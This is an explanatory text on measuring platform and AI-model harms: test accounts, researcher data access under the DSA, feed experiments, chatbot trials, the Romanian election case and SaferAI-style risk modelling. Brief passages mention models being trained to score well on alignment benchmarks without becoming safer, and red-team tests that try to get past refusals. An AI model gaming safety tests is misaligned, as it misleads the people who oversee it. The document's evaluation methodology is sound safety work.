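Outsiders can see what a recommender system shows by creating accounts and recording their feeds. Amnesty International did this in 2023, posing as 13-year-olds on TikTok. After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful. This was about ten times the volume shown to accounts that had not signalled that interest. Mystery shoppers do similar work on marketplaces, as they did on Temu.

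Test accounts are good evidence of what a feed can show someone who behaves in a certain way. In the recommender loop described earlier, researchers set k, the fraction of harmful videos that the account watches, and observe how exposure changes. This doesn't tell them how many real teenagers watch that fraction. A scripted account that watches every dieting video to the end may represent thousands of users or almost none.

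In *data donation*, volunteers request their own records from a platform, as EU data protection law entitles them to, and pass the records to researchers. In a 2024 study, Savvas Zannettou and colleagues collected 9.2 million video recommendations from 347 TikTok users this way. Because donated records come from real people, they can show when exposure is concentrated among a few of them, which an average hides. They also cover private channels that outside samples cannot reach, such as the WhatsApp groups that Liu and colleagues studied.

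The number of videos makes such studies look more precise than they are. A sample of 347 users provides only 347 observations of how exposure varies between people, however many videos each one watched. If 1% of users have extreme exposure, a sample of that size would contain three or four of them on average, with a 3% chance of containing none. Volunteers also differ from other users. People who are ashamed of what they watch may be the least willing to share it, and they may be the ones an assessor most needs to find.

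### Independent sampling across platforms

Independent researchers can apply the same definition to several platforms, which company figures don't allow. The most recent large attempt is *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) from Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation. The organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They searched for about 100 keywords in each language on five subjects: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics.

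For each platform and country, the researchers drew 500 posts at random, with a post's chance of selection proportional to its views. One fact-checker labelled all 500, and a second independently checked 100 of them. These are the estimated shares of false or misleading posts, with 95% intervals that allow for sample size and for disagreement between fact-checkers:

| Platform | Prevalence | Interval |
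|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% |

The estimate for YouTube is about seventy times as high as the company's own rate for late 2020. Both figures could be correct, because they measure different things. YouTube counted violations of its rules among all views, including views of music and football. Science Feedback counted misleading claims, whether or not they broke a rule, and only among posts on subjects prone to such claims. If, hypothetically, those subjects made up a tenth of TikTok's views, 25% of that tenth would be 2.5% of all views there.

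Even within these subjects, the measured share depends on which posts are counted. Science Feedback compared misleading posts with credible and unverifiable ones. It left out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading narrative without stating a clear falsehood. Including those posts in TikTok's total lowers the share of misleading posts from 25% to about 19%. Counting them as problematic, along with the misleading posts, raises TikTok's figure to 43%.

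The intervals don't account for another source of error, the choice of keywords. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and half were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". A different mix would probably have produced different percentages. The researchers also couldn't collect posts the same way on every platform, because only LinkedIn supplied the random sample they had requested. Weighting by views reduces the effect of a search tool that ranks misleading posts low, but it cannot account for posts the tool never returns.

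If the method stays the same, these problems affect comparisons over time less than they affect the percentages themselves. Between spring and October 2025, TikTok's figure rose from about 20% to 25% and YouTube's from about 8.5% to 12%, while Facebook, X and Instagram remained broadly stable. Some of these increases could still come from changes in the news or in how researchers obtained the data.

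The study also suggests that TikTok's count of labelled AI videos is incomplete. Across the six platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation that fact-checkers found had a visible label. That figure covers misleading posts, whose makers have more reason to hide their use of AI, so it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary AI videos TikTok missed.

### Access to platforms' data under Article 40

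Many of these weaknesses come from a lack of access to data that the platforms hold. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU two ways to obtain such data, as explained in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán handles most applications because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

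Researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts, under Article 40(12). Science Feedback used this route to ask six platforms for 200,000 random posts per language, in December 2024 and again in October 2025. LinkedIn provided the posts, TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data interfaces, and the researchers had to use search functions and outside tools for the other three.

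The Commission has begun to enforce this duty. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X had restricted who could apply, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked independent collection of public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision establishes that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their location or affiliation, or use contracts to ban automated data collection.

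Data that is not public, such as how exposure varies among users, requires a longer procedure under Article 40(4). It has been open since 29 October 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator, either in their own country or in the one where the platform is based. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they can protect the data, that they need it, and that the project concerns systemic risk or safeguards.
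2. The regulator in the platform's home country decides. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will get access.
3. The platform provides the data or asks the regulator to amend the request. It may do so if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets.
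4. If they disagree, the parties can try mediation.

Researchers must specify the data they want without seeing what the platform holds. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic flaw in the procedure. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but these are still superficial, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

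Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by Weller's talk on 16 September 2026, nearly a year after applications opened.

One rejected application shows how demanding the requirements for data access are. Two computer scientists and a lawyer from Dutch universities wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied the day the portal opened and were rejected on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven criteria. The applicants had not adequately justified the data and time periods they requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They also failed to prove that they were university researchers,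 because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

Platforms object that their data is highly sensitive and researchers might handle it carelessly. The concern has a basis, because an academic's app collected the data from millions of Facebook users that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used for political advertising. Weller replies that the same platforms regularly sell data. That weakens their case, but a leak of people's viewing histories would be just as harmful. Despite their rejection, Goanta and Iamnitchi defend strict safeguards and advise researchers to involve their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start.

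Privacy law also affects what platforms can measure. The EU's data protection authorities say that collecting less personal data can itself help to reduce systemic risks (EDPB, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). But finding the 1% of users with extreme exposure requires some record of what each person sees.

Measuring prevalence conflicts less with users' privacy than most research does, because assessors don't need names or complete histories. A platform could publish how many users saw no dieting videos in a week, fewer than ten, or more than a hundred, without identifying anyone. To check those figures, outsiders would need a random sample of the underlying videos to label independently.

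## Working out how much of a harm the platform or model caused

To work out how much harm a platform or model caused, an assessor has to compare what happened with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the platform, model or feature in question. Counting exposures isn't enough, because some teenagers who see extreme dieting videos would have developed an eating disorder anyway, and others would have found similar videos elsewhere.

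The amount of harm attributed to a platform or model depends on the alternative the assessor compares it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users of a video platform develop an eating disorder in a year. With a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, there would have been 900 cases. There would have been 850 if the platform had closed and its users had moved to rivals, and 700 if no platform had carried dieting videos. The feed's design then accounts for 100 cases, the platform for 150 and dieting videos in general for 300. The estimate for the feed is the most useful for choosing safeguards, because a provider can change its own feed but not its rivals'.

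### When one person's exposure affects another

The usual way to estimate a counterfactual is a randomised experiment. The platform removes dieting videos for randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Because the groups are random, any later difference beyond chance variation should come from the removal. But this works only if removing the videos for one user has no effect on the others. An effect on people who did not receive the treatment is called *spillover*.

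Suppose that users' scores on a distress questionnaire follow this invented rule:

harm = 10 + 2 × own exposure + 3 × share of contacts exposed

Own exposure is 1 for people who see the videos and 0 for those who don't. Contacts matter because friends compare their bodies and copy one another's diets. If the platform removes the videos for a random half of its users, everyone still has about half their contacts exposed. People who see the videos score 13.5 on average and the others score 11.5, so the estimated effect is 2. Removing the videos for everyone would lower the score from 15 to 10, an effect of 5. The estimate leaves out the harm that comes through contacts because both groups receive the same amount of it. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would still leave out this harm.

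Spillover can also make an effect look too large. Suppose each user sees five scam advertisements a month, and a platform tests a filter that blocks them all on half its users. If the scammers then spend their whole budget on the other half, those users see ten. The filter appears to spare each person ten scam advertisements a month, but using it for everyone would spare them only five.

One remedy is to randomise groups of connected users instead of individuals, as *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) proposed. If 80% of people's contacts belong to their own group, someone in an exposed group has 90% of their contacts exposed, and someone in an unexposed group has 10%. The experiment then recovers most of the full effect:

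| What the platform compares | Harm with own exposure | Harm without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, half of them exposed | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2 |
| Groups, half of them exposed | 14.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Everyone exposed and no one exposed | 15 | 10 | 5 |

*Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) tested this approach in simulations. It greatly reduced error when users formed tight clusters and influenced one another strongly, but helped less when the clusters were looser or the influence was weaker.

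Randomising groups rather than individuals makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another. With a million users in groups of 1,000, even a correlation of 0.01 within groups leaves about as much information as 91,000 independent users. Some companies also have testing systems built only for individuals, which would need considerable engineering work to handle groups, according to *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018).

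No grouping can capture an effect that reaches everyone. If a feed rewards anger and politicians make their speeches angrier in response, people in every group hear those speeches, including people who never use the platform.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta ran them with outside academics, who controlled the analysis and could publish whatever they found. Each experiment randomised individuals. One of the main outcomes was *affective polarisation*, the difference between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party.

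In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation did not change significantly. In a second experiment, about 23,000 Facebook users received feeds without reshared posts for three months, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). Their political attitudes also did not change significantly.

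A third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether "echo chambers" polarise people. The researchers studied 23,377 users for three months. They reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. But they note that the design could not capture the effects of earlier years of Facebook use, and that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it.

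*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the comparison feed in the chronological experiment was unusual. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. In a separate Meta dataset, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in the same period.

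Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes could account for much of that gap. If they lowered the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap would otherwise have been about 22% (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently and the drop began more than a month into the experiment.

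The original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds people received in late 2020, but it can't show what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month. The criticism also applies more to what people saw than to polarisation, which Bagchi and colleagues did not measure.

The experiment was also affected by spillover, because users with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and reshared (*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, 2025). It therefore could not show what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed.

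### Newer experiments on X and other platforms

Researchers have since found ways to test feeds without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension that reordered posts on X as people opened the site. The journal *Science* published the study in November 2025, according to Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*

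The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension altered their feeds for the last seven days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For some users, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Those users' feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, compared with a control group. For other users, the extension added such posts, and their feelings became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Users also reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions.

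In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm by paying 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

Switching the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of these users considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off barely changed users' views, so it did not simply reverse the effect of switching it on. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

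The algorithm showed people more conservative activists, and some users followed them and kept following them after returning to a chronological feed, which may explain the result. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

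The longest of these experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The difference between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

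### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Stray and colleagues found a tiny reduction, and seven of the eight main estimates by Nyhan and colleagues were also within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Both studies show that a moderate change to one person's feed has little effect on polarisation within months.

The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's good recommendations along with its bad ones, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted only hostile posts. Studies that switch an algorithm off measure only its reversible effects. Someone who learned a rumour from the feed, for example, doesn't forget it when the feed changes. So an assessor should not treat a null result from switching a feature off as evidence that introducing it did no harm.

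Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported no political effect if they had asked only about polarisation and party loyalty. Results can depend on the date too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a model in which a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of months, the opposite of what the field experiments found.

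None of the experiments can show how much of a country's polarisation comes from social media, because they altered only part of the feed for scattered individuals, whose friends, newspapers and politicians stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because people who post would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

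Other evidence suggests that social media accounts for only a limited share of polarisation. Levi Boxell and colleagues found in 2017 that US polarisation had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues identify three common misperceptions, one of which is that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. A platform can still contribute to a trend without being its main cause, and the DSA covers such contributions.

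### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Spillover is less of a problem with chatbots than with platforms, because most chatbot conversations involve only one person. It can still happen, for instance if people who confide in a chatbot have less time for their friends. The larger difficulty has been finding a suitable comparison.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of chatbot use. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive one, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers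 adjusted for their starting scores.

This last result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole study, but without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was responsible. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes.

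Adjusting for usage weakens the comparison of voice with text. At equal levels of use, people assigned to a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. But the assignment also affected use. People assigned to the expressive voice talked to it for 6.2 minutes a day, while those assigned to text typed for 4.4. Comparing only people with similar usage can undo the randomisation, because someone who types for six minutes may differ from someone who talks for six. An assessor would learn more by comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for use.

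*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people either to chat with Replika, an AI companion app, or to use no chatbot and play word games instead, for three weeks. The 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

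In a more precise experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. After a month, there was no discernible difference in emotional health between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI, with a margin of only 0.05 standard deviations. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood at first, but the benefit faded. The result suggests this design choice has little average effect on emotional health within a month. It doesn't show how using either kind of AI compares with using none.

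The newest studies are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. This doesn't establish whether the companion replaced human contact or people turned to it because they had little. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports benefits from stopping AI use.

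That finding is compatible with the Replika trial, because taking AI away from people who rely on it is different from giving it to people who don't. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. To learn about dependence among established users, an assessor needs to study them, preferably for longer than a month.

Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. If a chatbot causes a crisis in one user in 2,000, a trial of 500 users has a 78% chance of including no cases, but a population of 100 million users would include 50,000. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, concludes that studies have documented dependence-like use in some subgroups but have not yet measured its causal effect across a population. To find rare harms, assessors would need reports from doctors and crisis services as well as trials.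 They would then need a way to compare the people affected with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

### Romania's annulled presidential election

Experiments can rarely answer questions about a single past event. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent candidate who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending.

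On 4 December the country's president declassified intelligence reports that alleged a coordinated campaign. According to the reports, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and influencers received undeclared payments. The reports also pointed to similarities with Russian operations elsewhere. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, citing manipulation of voters, unequal access to online publicity and undeclared funding.

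Even if every allegation is true, that would not establish that TikTok affected the result. Coordinated accounts may have posted videos that few people saw. TikTok's recommender may have promoted the videos because of those accounts, or because ordinary users liked them. Many viewers may already have supported Georgescu. To establish TikTok's role, an assessor would need to know how many voters saw the videos, how many of the views came from manipulation and how many votes those views changed.

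Georgescu finished nearly four percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate, and the top two went through to the run-off. The campaign on TikTok put Georgescu in the run-off only if it supplied about a sixth or more of the candidate's votes, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen minor candidates. Neither the court nor the declassified reports gave an estimate of how many votes the campaign supplied.

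Romania's repeat election in May 2025 does not provide the missing counterfactual, because the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing and the allegations were widely known by then. TikTok's records would be more useful, but the Irish regulator rejected the Dutch researchers' application for some of them.

In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned courts against annulling elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. It also noted that it is hard to prove that online campaigning broke the law and affected a result. Annulment is an extreme remedy because it cancels valid votes along with any that manipulation produced.

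On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the DSA over its policies on political advertising and paid political content, and over the possible manipulation of its recommender system. The Commission is examining whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced these risks, so it could find a breach without showing that TikTok changed the election result. It had announced no finding in this case by early 2026.

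### How much proof to require

Article 34 of the DSA requires providers to assess "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on elections and civic debate. The word "foreseeable" matters because providers must assess some new features before launch, when they cannot yet have caused harm. The *Amazon* judgment fits this reading, since the court upheld the duties without finding that Amazon's shop had caused harm.

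In its first published assessment, X argued that a platform's influence on elections is difficult to prove. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) criticises X for using this difficulty to play down the risk. The criticism is fair because X holds much of the evidence that would settle the question. If regulators accepted uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, platforms would benefit from not running experiments and from refusing to share data.

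The opposite worry is that regulators will demand safeguards against harms that nobody has shown to exist. X's assessment treats restrictions on content as a systemic risk in themselves. Budak and colleagues argue that public claims about online misinformation often go far beyond what the research supports. A platform that demotes lawful political posts certainly harms the people who wrote them, but may bring no benefit. Article 35 requires safeguards to be effective and proportionate, and an assessor can hardly judge either without some evidence that the feature contributes to the harm.

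Much of this dispute disappears if the standard of proof depends on the decision. A plausible path to harm should be enough to list a risk and investigate it. Imposing a safeguard requires more evidence, and how much more depends on the safeguard's downsides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed may be distorting political debate, and that if it is, either of two measures would prevent 100 units of harm. Labelling paid political videos has downsides equivalent to 5 units of harm, and demoting a broad category of lawful posts has downsides equivalent to 60. Labelling is then worthwhile if the probability that the feed causes the harm is above 5%, but demotion only if it is above 60%.

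The numbers depend on how people weigh lost speech against damage to debate, but the calculation shows why an assessor can reasonably support one safeguard and reject another on the same evidence. It also gives a platform a reason to test the less restrictive safeguard first, on randomly chosen groups of users, because the results would change the probability used to decide whether the more restrictive one is justified.

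## Estimating the risk a general-purpose AI model poses to society

A provider has no users to run experiments on before it releases a new AI model, and it often has no past cases of the worst harms to count. The Code of Practice sets out steps for turning a written scenario into a risk estimate. Much of the uncertainty comes from inferring what might happen in society from what the model did in a test.

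### The Code's steps

Suppose a provider fears that its model could help criminals attack hospitals with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. This invented case shows what each step produces:

| Step | What the provider does | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Describes who attacks whom, and how | "A moderately skilled gang uses the model to break into regional hospitals and lock patient records" |
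| Outside information | Studies past incidents, interviews specialists and checks what rival models can do | The usual number, success rate and cost of such attacks without the model |
| Model evaluations | Sets the model hacking tasks, tries to get past its refusals, and compares people working with and without it | Test scores, and a measure of how much the model helps |
| Risk modelling | Connects this evidence to each step of the attack, for instance with a risk-path diagram | An account of which steps the model makes easier |
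| Risk estimation | Puts the pieces together | The probability and severity of the harm, in words or numbers |
| Monitoring after release | Collects incident reports, signs of misuse and outside testers' findings | Evidence that the estimate was too high or too low |

The provider may have to repeat these steps. Incident records should shape the tests, and a surprising test result may require a new scenario. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks reveals only the abilities that someone thought to look for.

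The Code requires state-of-the-art methods but lets providers choose the form of their risk estimates. Examples in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code include a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and ranges of probability and damage in euros. Two providers could therefore both comply even if nobody can compare their estimates. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, providers also define their acceptance tiers by what the model can do, and may leave risk estimates out of those tiers.

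The rules for monitoring are firmer, and in most cases require the provider to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Access to the less protected version lets outsiders study inherent risk directly, which they can rarely do with a platform.

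A provider can also discover that an earlier estimate relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its risk rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons in August 2026. It had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### From a test score to a harm

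A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, and safety benchmarks measure how often it behaves harmfully, for example by answering a dangerous request. Neither kind measures how much harm a model does to society.

Model A answers 10% of the dangerous requests in a safety benchmark and model B answers 2%. Model A has a million users and model B has 500 million. If one user in 10,000 makes a dangerous request each month, A gives 10 dangerous answers a month and B gives 1,000. B may also be more capable, in which case more of its answers will work. To estimate the number of victims, an assessor would also have to know how many people act on the answers, how many could have found the same help elsewhere, and how often someone stops them.

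*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk, and that a model less capable than the most advanced ones can still be dangerous. It proposes a "dual trigger", under which regulators would consider both a model's capabilities and its harmful tendencies when deciding whether to classify it as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published this external study, which does not represent the Commission's position. A separate study in the same collection covers a model's reach.

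Testing would have two tiers to save money. Every general-purpose model would undergo cheap capability tests and a quick check for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Expensive tests for particular dangers would follow only for models that scored above a threshold, raised a warning or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis.

The proposal would catch some models that a computing threshold misses, but it relies on safety benchmarks that are not ready. Vanschoren says cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test has an AI try to persuade another AI to hand over money, which is weak evidence of how people would respond. The main example for loss of control is a measure, developed by the research organisation METR, of how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. This measures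 a capability, so it can't serve as the independent second trigger.

Safety scores can also improve without the model becoming safer. Ajeya Cotra points out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

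### Breaking a scenario into factors

Some researchers try to bridge the gap between scores and harms with arithmetic. The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the most detailed methods, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe. They treat the yearly harm from a type of attack as a product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

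In the hospital case, if 30 gangs each made 10 attempts a year, and each attempt had a 2% chance of success and caused €500,000 of damage when it succeeded, the expected damage would be €3 million a year. These figures are invented.

An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its probability of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a gang gets into a hospital's network 80% of the time, then reaches the patient records 5% of the time, and then manages to lock them 50% of the time. Multiplying these gives the 2%. An AI model that raised the first step to 90% would increase the total only to 2.25%, but one that raised the second step to 15% would triple the number of successful attacks. Testers and defenders should therefore concentrate on the second step, which is the bottleneck.

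Analysts first estimate the four factors for a world without AI, using past incidents where they can, and then estimate how much a model would change each one. Because the factors are multiplied, a model that raised all four by half would make the expected damage about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

### Asking experts for ranges

Nobody has measured most of these changes, so analysts ask experts to estimate them. Murray and colleagues link their questions to benchmarks by showing an expert a task and asking, in effect, "If this were the hardest task a model could reliably solve, how likely would a gang using it be to complete this step?" Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve relating benchmark score to the probability of completing the step.

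For each question, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts answer alone, discuss their differences, and then answer again. The analysts combine the second set of answers. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

To check their figures for a world without AI, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three. This shows that one reviewer was paying attention and could recognise implausible figures, but not that the other nine were accurate.

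A computer then combines the ranges by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which it repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies them. One draw for the hospital case might pick 50 gangs, 6 attempts, a 3% success rate and €400,000 of damage, for a total of €3.6 million. After thousands of draws, the analyst can count how often the total exceeded a given amount and conclude, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than €17 million of damage a year.

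### Ninefold or 81-fold

The width of the final range depends heavily on whether the errors in the factors are related. Suppose each of the four hospital figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some figures will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Their combined spread on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of factors, so the total is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4 = 3² = 9. If all four errors move together, nothing cancels and the factor is 3⁴ = 81.

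| | Errors independent | Errors move together |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty either way | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Middle estimate | €3 million | €3 million |
| Range | €0.3 million to €27 million | €0.04 million to €243 million |
| Average over all draws | About €7 million | About €106 million |

The averages assume that each threefold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average is about fifteen times higher when the errors move together, because a few draws are enormous. The middle estimate is the same in both columns, so an assessor who reported only that number would hide the difference.

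Errors in the four factors are likely to be correlated. An expert who overrates AI's usefulness to criminals will probably set all four too high. Murray and colleagues partly address this by taking all the factors in a given draw from the same expert, which keeps an optimist's low figures together. But if every expert makes the same mistake, the simulation cannot reveal it. More gangs will also attempt attacks if attacks succeed more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model this link.

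### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI and its partners applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the best AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine, and that a model that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks they used would increase it much further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase in every kind of attack, and AI did not consistently favour either amateurs or skilled attackers. Among fourteen categories of attacker tactics, AI appeared to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage.

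The evidence for these findings is limited. Nine human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts but often much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts also predicted less total risk and were more certain about it. If the human experts were right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

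The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and their estimates of AI's effect diverged more as the benchmark task became harder. The method's estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, the models the AI Act targets. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

### The argument over numbers

The researchers calculate the totals, even though they do not trust them, because numbers make assumptions visible. Two assessors who both call the ransomware risk "moderate" may agree by accident, because one expects many small attacks and the other expects a single ruinous one. Once they have to fill in four factors, they will notice the difference and can look for evidence about the factor they disagree on. Numerical predictions can also be shown to be wrong. A prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any outcome,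 but if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded damage stays flat, its makers have to revisit it.

The usual objection to numerical risk estimates is that they seem more precise than they are. A figure of €3 million looks like a measurement, and a busy official may remember it and forget the range. Defenders reply that the range is part of the estimate, and that if the risk is only described as "low", the uncertainty is just as large but readers cannot see or question it.

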